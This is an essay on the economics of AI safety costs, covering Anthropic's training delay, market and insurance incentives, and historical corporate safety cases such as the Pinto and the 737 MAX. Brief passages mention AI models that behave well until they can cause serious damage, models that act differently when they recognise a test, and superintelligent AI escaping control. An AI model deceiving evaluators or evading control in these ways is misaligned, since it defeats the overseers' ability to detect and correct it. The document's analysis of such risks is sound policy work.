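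Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but thinks that other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of them. He is more critical of the general strategy. If Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", as he believes, persuading other companies to copy them does not make up for drawing those companies into a faster race. On that view, a high w would not be enough, because Anthropic would be using up its lead on the wrong standard.

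### What the record says about w

Six weeks is about 1.4 months. If Anthropic was five months ahead of OpenAI in November, it offered to give up at least 28 per cent of its lead, and if it was two months ahead, about 70 per cent. Measured by lost research progress instead of calendar time, the delay is only a few per cent of the lead. If OpenAI is waiting just as long, Anthropic has given up almost none of its lead, and the decision hardly tests whether it is willing to do so.

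GPT-4 suggests a w of about 0.4 in 2022 and 2023, but OpenAI then had a much longer lead and far fewer customers to lose. The delays companies have announced since then have lasted weeks. Companies also routinely put resources into safety, such as the 6 per cent of research compute that Anthropic used for it. No company has announced that it would let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety.

This doesn't prove that w is low. A company with a five-month lead and a w of 0.3 would accept a six-week delay and refuse a year-long one. So would a company with the same lead and a w of 1, because a year is longer than its whole lead. Only a tax of between one and a half and five months would distinguish them, and neither company has publicly faced such a choice since GPT-4.

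The sample is also small and unrepresentative. It covers two companies, which chose what to disclose, and it leaves out any safety measure that managers rejected in private. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may behave differently. The day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent progress.

January may provide a better test. If Anthropic decides that its security or alignment isn't good enough and extends the delay to three or four months while its rivals carry on training, it will lose most of any lead it plausibly has over OpenAI. If it starts on time, outsiders will need to know what it achieved during the six-week delay to tell whether it was ready or just unwilling to wait longer.

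## When safe methods earn back their cost

The net tax of a safety measure is its cost minus everything the developer gains from it. If the net tax is negative, the measure leaves the developer better off, and the developer doesn't have to give up any of its lead. Some writers on AI safety call such a measure an alignment windfall, meaning an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to raise its profits within about a year.

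Training on human feedback is the usual example of a safe method whose benefits offset its drawbacks. With it, InstructGPT lost some points on academic tests but became a better product. Tools for looking inside a model may be another example, since engineers can use them both to look for deception and to trace ordinary faults.

Extra sales can cover the cost of a safety measure. Suppose a measure requires 10 per cent more compute, which would normally shorten a developer's lead by two weeks over a rival whose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the measure also makes the model more reliable, and revenue from new customers buys 15 per cent more compute, k is 1.10 / 1.15, or 0.957. The developer's lead then grows by about a week.

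A reputation for care can also help a developer hire. By the formula Tadepalli uses, 5 per cent more research labour speeds up research by 2.7 per cent, which almost exactly offsets the slowdown from moving 6 per cent of research compute to safety. This benefit will probably shrink as AI does more of the research.

Finally, preventing incidents saves time. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training for weeks in the summer of 2026. If monitoring delays a developer by three days a year but cuts the yearly chance of a two-week stoppage from 50 to 10 per cent, it prevents an average of 5.6 days of stoppage a year, a net gain of 2.6 days.

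### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety a market would produce if everyone cared only about profit. In this market, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model saves the agencies money, but it sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

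The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much extra safety training to do itself, and competes for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / N^β

In this formula, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is how expensive the mistakes are, and N is the effective amount of safety data. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of mistakes. The provider's data are less relevant to an agency than the agency's own, so n examples from the provider count as n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = ½, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of an agency's own, but they help every agency at once.

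The provider pays nothing when an agency's chatbot makes a mistake, but it still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. If a regulator moved part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match, and neither profits nor safety would change. Adding new liability would increase safety if training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it might reduce safety, because it would also make the whole business less profitable.

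Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. With five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas imply that each agency aims for 53 per cent more safety data than a cartel would choose. But more competition doesn't always mean more safety, because extra competitors leave each agency with fewer sales to protect. Going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by about 17 per cent.

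The provider tends to invest too little because it keeps only part of the value it creates. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and has a ρ of ½, it supplies about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies also do some training, they make up the difference, so the final product is just as safe. This is wasteful because five agencies each pay for work that the provider could have done once.

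The shortfall is larger when accidents hurt people who receive no compensation. Without such harm, the five agencies aim for 97 per cent of the safety data that would be best for everyone in the market. If preventable accidents cost consumers ten times what they cost the agencies, the figure falls to about 32 per cent. But if training can't prevent most of the harm, a safer model might increase it, because people would use the model more.

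Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that safety data never make an AI model less useful. The analysis therefore covers who might pay a development tax, but not whether buyers would accept a performance tax. It also leaves out any race between providers. In an extension with several providers, competition lowers their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, provided that agencies find it hard to switch. But no provider gains by releasing a model early, which is the main temptation for a real developer.

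### What buyers have paid for so far

Business customers seem to pay for reliability. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company towards Anthropic's model because they felt it was more secure. Anthropic's rivals were considerably cheaper, but most businesses were willing to pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks.

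Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated from a survey that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, compared with 25 per cent for OpenAI. OpenAI disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they are weak evidence that safety attracts customers, because Kahn attributes Anthropic's success largely to better performance, particularly at writing code. A convincing test would need two equally capable models that differed in safety and price.

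According to Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive, customers want to know, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" That is close to the usual definition of alignment, at least for tasks where the customer can check the answer. Some also value a chatbot that outsiders can't trick into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech, since it carries the company's name. Kahn warned that customers may become less willing to pay extra as the performance gap between models narrows. Customers could then choose between two similar models based on safety, but they could also choose based on price.

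Insurance could put a more exact price on safety. A firm with a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing $10 million to an AI mistake would pay at least $200,000 a year to insure against it. If a safer model halved that chance, the insurer could cut the premium by $100,000, and the firm could spend up to that much more on the model.

In 2026, many insurers were withdrawing from AI risks. Jergler (2026) reported in August that insurers were preparing to exclude these risks, in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster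 than they were adding coverage for it.

A firm without AI insurance has to bear the whole loss, so it should be more interested in a safer model. But many firms have lost their cover without knowing it, so they get no premium discount and see no reason to worry. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government policies to build a proper market for AI insurance. Until that market exists, insurance is unlikely to repay much of the alignment tax.

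### The race to the top

Amodei thinks that market pressure can spread safe practices through the industry, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it can still compete, and rivals then copy the practice under pressure from recruits, customers and the media. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

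If the race to the top works, safety practices put the company that started it at less of a disadvantage, because rivals that copy them take on the same delay. But the strategy works best for a leading company, and a leader also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei concedes. Whether the strategy reduces risk overall depends on how much safer it makes rivals and how much sooner it brings dangerous systems, and nobody has measured either. Amodei gives another reason for staying near the front in TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, where he calls the dangers of AI "an empirical question" that researchers can answer only by building and studying powerful systems.

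Mowshowitz objects that the safety standard Anthropic spreads to its rivals is far too low to justify a faster race. If adequate safety takes eight months and the best company spends two, persuading every rival to spend two still leaves all of them six months short. Mowshowitz also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can put this pressure on rivals from second place. I think this is the stronger objection because it applies even if Anthropic's standard is adequate.

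Some of the pressure from recruits may also be feigned. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise a practice they don't much care about, and mislead Anthropic's rivals about what attracts staff. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

*Don’t rely on a race to the top* accepts that unhappy customers make developers fix unreliable models, sometimes within days, but argues that this pressure doesn't get every developer to adopt safe enough practices. Developers can also be slow to imitate each other. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own, which is longer than any lead Anthropic plausibly has today. The post therefore recommends regulation to raise the minimum standard as well.

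*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that if only careful companies adopt a costly safety method, they will slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. ("P(doom)" is the probability of an AI catastrophe.) This is a serious objection to methods with a positive net tax, but it doesn't apply to alignment windfalls, because a reckless company that wants to make money has the same reason to adopt them as a careful one.

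A reputation for safety can also harm a company. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale filing that its stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also read it as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run, so it was willing to do a little more for safety than he had inferred. But investors who believe Anthropic will lose without recursive self-improvement have a strong reason to want speed.

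### Failures that customers don't notice

Customers can reward safety only when they can see the difference. If a model gets one task in fifty wrong, a busy firm will notice within days and may change supplier. But if a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage, customers will think it reliable until then. They have no reason to pay extra for a rival model whose developer spent months checking it for hidden misalignment, because both seem to work equally well.

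Even a company that knows about the danger has too little reason to prevent it, because its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* put Anthropic's value at $965 billion before the share sale. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, and a safety measure would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to the world but just under $1 billion to the shareholders. A company that considered only its shareholders' money would refuse to pay $3 billion for it.

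Insurance doesn't close this gap. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that a catastrophic incident could cost more than insurers can cover. Its insurance didn't fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. These give it more reason to prevent such losses, but it can't pay out more than it has.

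In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contained little about the risks to everyone else. That is to be expected of a document written for shareholders. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that liability for harm is necessary but can't ensure safety without regulation.

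### Which costs the market will cover

The table gives rough judgements, based on who benefits from each kind of safety work and whether they can see the benefit.

| Safety work | Who benefits most | How much of the cost the market is likely to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions and report facts accurately | Customers, in daily use | Most or all |
| Preventing leaks and embarrassing answers | Businesses that put their name on a chatbot | Most |
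| Protecting a model from theft | The developer, and the public | Much, up to the value of the lead |
| Monitoring agents during training and use | The developer, customers and outsiders | Part |
| Filtering requests for help with weapons | The public | Little, apart from reputation and liability |
| Checking for hidden misalignment, and research on aligning superintelligent AI | Everyone, possibly years later | Little |
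| Delaying a more capable model | The public, and rivals | Almost none, unless customers expect the model to be unreliable |

Developers can therefore recover development taxes most easily from the market, particularly when the work also improves the product. A performance tax is harder to recover because customers notice a less capable model immediately. They may accept a slightly slower model if it makes fewer mistakes, but they gain nothing from a refusal to answer a legitimate question. The cost of a long delay is even harder to recover. A bank might wait two weeks for an agent that won't delete its records, but it has no commercial reason to wait a year while the developer studies how to align a superintelligence.

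## How market leaders in other industries handled safety costs

Frontier AI developers have made only a handful of public decisions about safety costs since 2023, while airlines, power companies and carmakers have made thousands over several decades, many with documented results. If a market lead makes companies more careful, profitable companies should have fewer accidents than struggling ones, and companies with few rivals should cut fewer corners on safety than companies with many.

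### Profits, competition and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the effect of profits on 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's operating margin in one year with its accidents in the next, because an accident also reduces profits in the year it happens. The comparison allowed for flight length, foreign routes, experience, Alaskan weather and the general improvement in air safety. In simplified form, the model is

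accidents = flights × e^(β × margin + other factors)

Rose estimated β at −0.97, where a negative value means that more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. At that estimate, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with about 7 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years. That is evidence against the explanation that good managers are just good at both profits and safety.

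The effect came mostly from smaller airlines. For the smallest group, the same rise in margin went with about a fifth fewer accidents in the airline-by-airline comparison. For the largest group, Rose found no clear effect. More profitable small and medium airlines also reported fewer near-misses and other incidents, while more profitable large airlines reported more, though airlines differ in how much they report. More money seems to make a small company safer when it is short of funds, but the study gives little reason to think it does the same for a large company.

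According to Brigham Young University, a later study by its researcher Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. A plausible reason is that an airline just short of its goal can still reach it by skimping on safety, while one far above or below has less to gain. If AI companies behave similarly, the risk would be greatest when a company is slightly behind or slightly ahead of a rival.

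#### Nuclear plants after deregulation

From the late 1990s, electric utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete on price, and many people expected the competition to make the plants less safe. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used difference-in-differences, comparing changes at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation. If emergency shutdowns had fallen from 10 to 6 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others, for example, the method would attribute two of the four avoided shutdowns to the sale.

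Hausman found that safety improved after the plants were sold, with fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, even though the plants generated more electricity. Hausman (2014) suggested that owners had become more careful because a reactor is cheap to run once built, so every day out of service loses a lot of profit. This incentive depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, so that the owner loses sales when the plant endangers the public.

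The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found the deterioration that opponents of the sales had feared, but neither could measure the risk of a meltdown, which matters most.

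Longer licensing reviews, which are close to a time-to-deployment tax, may have made nuclear reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors with longer reviews before they were licensed to operate had fewer reportable safety events once running. The correlation held even after many statistical controls, but it does not establish causation.

#### Garages that pass dirty cars

Competition lowered standards among garages that test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 sites in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. An owner whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and takes the repair work elsewhere.

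About 7 per cent of cars failed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. There was no such pattern at sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose.

Each additional nearby rival increased leniency about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. But new garages started out stricter. By the study's figures, they became more lenient than established garages only when they had five or more rivals nearby. The average was 1.6, so new garages were generally not the more lenient group.

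The design of the test mattered more. Mechanics can make a faulty car pass by clearing its stored error codes, and the rules made this easier for cars built before 2001. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for those cars, but made almost no difference for newer cars, which faced a stricter version of the test. New York could therefore remove the effect of competition by making the test stricter, without reducing the number of competitors.

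Volkswagen cheated on emissions by fitting its cars with devices that detected when they were being tested in a laboratory and changed how the cars behaved, much as some AI models act differently when they recognise a test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used emissions measured on the road rather than in the laboratory, and linked fierce competition to more cheating among carmakers.

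Less competition isn't always better, though. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The agreement kept down their spending on clean air. Competition among many small companies doesn't always lead to misconduct, either. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that they can stay honest if new competition pushes them into separate niches, or if the wrongdoing would provoke a strong emotional reaction.

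### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo began fitting three-point seat belts in 1959 and then let other carmakers use its patent without charge. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented a three-point belt four years earlier, but many people now credit Volvo with the invention. Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin designed a better belt that people could fasten with one hand.

Volvo was a small carmaker by world standards, so this isn't an example of a market leader giving up some of its lead for safety. The belt was also cheap, since it needed only webbing, a buckle and three anchor points, and it didn't make the car slower or noticeably delay production. Giving up licence fees also earned Volvo a reputation for safety that has helped it sell cars ever since.

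The danger was obvious, and Volvo soon had evidence that the belt reduced it. In 1967 Bohlin published an analysis of 28,000 accidents in which nobody wearing the belt had died at speeds below 60 miles an hour, while people without belts had died at both low and high speeds. But a free design and good evidence were not enough to make people use the belt. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, yet only about one in seven Americans wore them in the early 1980s. Use rose sharply after states required people to wear them.

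### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and produced about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The next year, DuPont publicly promised to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be harmful. It then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence was too weak, and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely.

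In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont backed international limits in 1986, and governments agreed to them in the Montreal Protocol a year later. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still refused when three US senators asked the company to keep its 1975 promise. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

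The dates don't fit well with either the view of some people that DuPont was a responsible market leader or the view of others that it plotted to get an old product banned so it could sell a newer, more expensive one. A responsible leader would probably have acted sooner, and a company with a plot already in place would have had no reason to refuse the senators that month. But DuPont did expect to profit from substitutes. They cost several times as much to make, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were still legal.

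CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so it could have afforded to stop making them at any time. Between 1975 and 1988, its market position changed much less than the evidence and the rules did. DuPont had objected that if only the United States limited CFCs, it would lose sales to foreign producers. A treaty that also bound those producers removed most of that disadvantage, just as a common standard brings T, the tax in months, close to zero.

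### The Ford Pinto

The best-known story about a company refusing to pay for safety, that of the Ford Pinto, is partly wrong. Ford began selling the small, cheap car in 1970, and its fuel tank could burst if another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) argued that Ford waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed that they wouldn't be profitable. Many people remember the story as Ford calculating that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than fitting an $11 part.

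Mother Jones (1977) also printed the figures from Ford's memorandum:

benefits = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 injuries × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

costs = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

These figures concern fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. They cover 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, when only a little over two million Pintos were on the road. The law professor Gary Schwartz, whose research Overlawyered summarises, found that the memorandum was about American cars in general. The $200,000 was a federal estimate of what a death costs society, not Ford's estimate of what it would pay a victim's family. Even the Center for Auto Safety, a severe critic of Ford, describes the document as an analysis the company used to oppose a federal safety standard.

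So the memorandum wasn't the basis for the Pinto's design, but it does show Ford objecting to a standard that would have applied to its rivals as well. Ford could not have lost ground to them by meeting the standard, so competition alone doesn't explain the objection.

#### What the court record shows

The evidence in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), decided by the California Court of Appeal, is more damaging to Ford than the famous memorandum. The case arose from a 1972 crash in which a car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a freeway at 28 to 37 miles an hour. The Pinto's driver died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned but survived.

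Ford wanted the car to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. In what the court called "a rush project", styling came before engineering and left only 9 or 10 inches of space behind the rear axle to absorb a crash. Ford's own tests at 21 miles an hour punctured the tank. The court listed the price of a set of changes:

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Stronger rear structure | $4.20 |
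| Smooth axle housing, without exposed bolts | $2.10 |
| Better bumper | $2.60 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Total | $15.30 |

Together, these changes would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour with a car like the one that hit Grimshaw's. They would have added less than 1 per cent to the Pinto's target price.

At a meeting in April 1971, managers also considered a report recommending that Ford save $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protective tank covers or linings to all the cars that needed them. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that the company's most senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead because of the cost. The court had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the victims, who had won at trial, so its account is not neutral, but it is based on Ford's own reports and test results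 as well as Copp's testimony.

Ford was the second-largest American carmaker and could easily have paid for the safety changes, which would have cost $15.30 per car. Its engineers could see a danger that its customers couldn't. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, enough to change about eight million cars, but the trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, enough for about 230,000. Changing the roughly 1.5 million cars Ford eventually recalled would have cost about $23 million, so the reduced award was not much of a deterrent by itself. Ford also had to pay for the recall and other lawsuits, and its reputation suffered.

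The Pinto may not have been an unusually deadly car overall. Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) relays Malcolm Gladwell's argument that its design and safety record were similar to those of the Chevrolet Vega, the Volkswagen Beetle and other small cars of the time. Both this and the court's findings can be true, because fires after rear-end collisions cause only a small share of road deaths, so a car with a specific defect can still have an average safety record. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three young women died in another Pinto fire in 1978. Epstein describes the hostile publicity that built up before the trial, which Ford managed to move to another town. The jury acquitted the company.

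### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The race with Airbus, which many people blame, was only part of the cause.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. Competition therefore explains why Boeing chose a quicker and cheaper project, and it explains much of the pressure on the project's timetable.

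Boeing was keen to avoid extra training for pilots of the 737 MAX. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. That is only about 1 per cent of the list price, but extra training would also have weakened one of the MAX's main attractions, easy conversion from older 737s. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and more training.

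MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two and reading both would have cost Boeing very little. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development without properly reassessing the danger. It assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within seconds, even though one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator, a delay that would have been catastrophic in flight. Airbus was under the same competitive pressure and didn't make these mistakes with the A320neo.

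Regulation also failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and some of its officials didn't know how powerful MCAS had become. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came just over three months after the estimate.

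Passengers could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer aircraft. Savage observes that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, but airlines rarely compete on it openly. Boeing had the money to be careful, since it spent more than $40 billion buying back shares between 2013 and 2019. It finally paid through a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months in the United States and cost the company roughly $20 billion.

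### Waymo, Uber and Cruise

Driverless cars are the closest of these cases to frontier AI, and they best fit the argument for a careful leader. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had a head start and a rich parent company. It abandoned an early motorway driving system after employees testing it stopped paying attention and one fell asleep. It didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020.

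Uber started years later and was desperate to catch up. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said Uber needed driverless cars to survive, because a rival without drivers could undercut its whole business. In race-model terms, Uber's enmity was high. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Federal investigators found that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as one. Uber hadn't designed its software to account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and had recently cut the staff in each vehicle from two to one. The remaining operator was looking at a phone. Keeping the second employee and the emergency braking would have cost little compared with Uber's research budget. Uber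 suspended its tests for nine months and gave up the business in 2020.

General Motors' Cruise was Waymo's closest competitor and was expanding quickly in 2023. That October, a driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said Cruise had not been open about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

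Waymo is ahead partly because it was careful, so its lead can't fully explain its care. Uber and Cruise dropped out after accidents that Waymo avoided. Waymo has still had to recall its software, for instance after a car hit a utility pole in 2024. Its parent, Alphabet, could also fund it for more than a decade without a profit, which few competitors could match.

### Did the strongest companies pay?

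The table sets out the seven companies' positions and choices. The ratings of strength are judgements.

| Company | Position | Safer choice | Who could see the danger | Paid before serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Small | A cheap belt | Everyone | Yes |
| DuPont | World leader | Giving up about 2 per cent of revenue | Scientists | No |
| Ford | Second in the US | About $15 on a $2,000 car | Its engineers | No |
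| Boeing | One of two dominant firms | A second sensor and perhaps more training | Some of its staff | No |
| Waymo | Leader | Years of extra testing | Its engineers, and regulators in part | Mostly |
| Uber | Well behind | A second operator and a working brake | Its engineers | No |
| Cruise | Close second | Slower expansion | Its engineers, and regulators in part | No |

Of the four strong companies, only Waymo paid for safety in time, and of the three weaker ones, only Volvo did. We can't conclude from seven hand-picked companies that market strength makes no difference. But Ford and Boeing refused to pay safety costs of around 1 per cent, so it's hard to blame their failures on a lack of resources, and in terms of the inequality T ≤ w × L, their w was too low.

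Managers may have resisted cheap fixes partly because the fixes threatened valuable selling points, a loss that the quoted price leaves out. Extra crush space conflicted with the Pinto's styling, and more attention to MCAS could have forced Boeing to break its promise about pilot training. AI companies could face a similar problem if a small change to a model's training meant repeating months of tests.

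Knowing about the danger wasn't enough to make companies change either. Employees at Ford, Boeing and Uber had worrying test results or design information that customers and outsiders lacked. The companies changed course when harm became public and somebody outside could stop them or make them pay. DuPont faced a treaty, Ford faced a recall and a federal standard for rear-end collisions, and Boeing and Cruise lost permission to operate.

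Liability has a weaker record in these cases because it usually came after people had died, but it can still make companies more careful if they expect it. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examines an American law that makes reactor owners help pay for a nuclear accident, even at someone else's plant. Raising their contributions gives owners more reason to install safety systems quickly. The industry's total contribution was then about $660 million, far less than a major accident could cost.

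Regulation seems to predict whether market leaders accepted safety costs better than market strength does, but only where regulators could see the danger themselves. New York's stricter emissions test worked because it was hard to fake. The FAA had the power to stop the 737 MAX but lacked some of the information, and it didn't use that power even after the first crash.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that an AI regulator would create long queues and put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that restaurants and carmakers compete vigorously under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. These examples show that regulation need not end competition at home, but they don't address competition with China. DuPont had the same objection to rules that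 bound only American companies, and it took a treaty to resolve that objection.

### How AI differs

People remember cases with notable outcomes, such as the failures of the Pinto and the 737 MAX or the success of Volvo's seat belt. A company that quietly paid for safety and then had no accident gets little coverage, so famous cases probably make companies look more reckless than they are. The statistical studies avoid this problem, but they measure fairly common events, such as airline accidents and reactor shutdowns. A company that is good at preventing those may still be bad at preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

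Most of these races were also much slower than the AI race. Boeing delivered its first 737 MAX 16 months after Airbus delivered its first A320neo and still sold thousands, because airlines order aircraft years ahead and don't like retraining their pilots. Sixteen months is longer than any lead Anthropic plausibly has over any rival. Many AI customers can switch suppliers within days, so an AI company has more reason than Boeing had to fear even a short delay.

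Market share is a poor substitute for a lead in months. DuPont's quarter of the CFC market shows how much it sold, not how long a competitor would have needed to match its products. A company can keep a large share for years after a rival has overtaken it technically, because of customers' habits, long contracts or a dealer network. These cases can show whether powerful companies tend to be careful, but they can't be used to estimate w.

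An AI catastrophe might not be repairable in the way these accidents were, because nobody could recall a superintelligent system that had escaped human control. Ford recalled the Pinto, regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and Boeing rewrote its software. Even the ozone layer is recovering, although scientists don't expect the Antarctic hole to close until around 2066.

Engineers at Ford and Boeing also had a good idea of how to fix the problem, whereas nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent AI, so the alignment tax may be far more than 1 per cent. AI executives have a reason for care that Ford's managers lacked, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. But as Tan's race model shows, that reason has no effect on a company that expects an equally dangerous rival to go ahead regardless.
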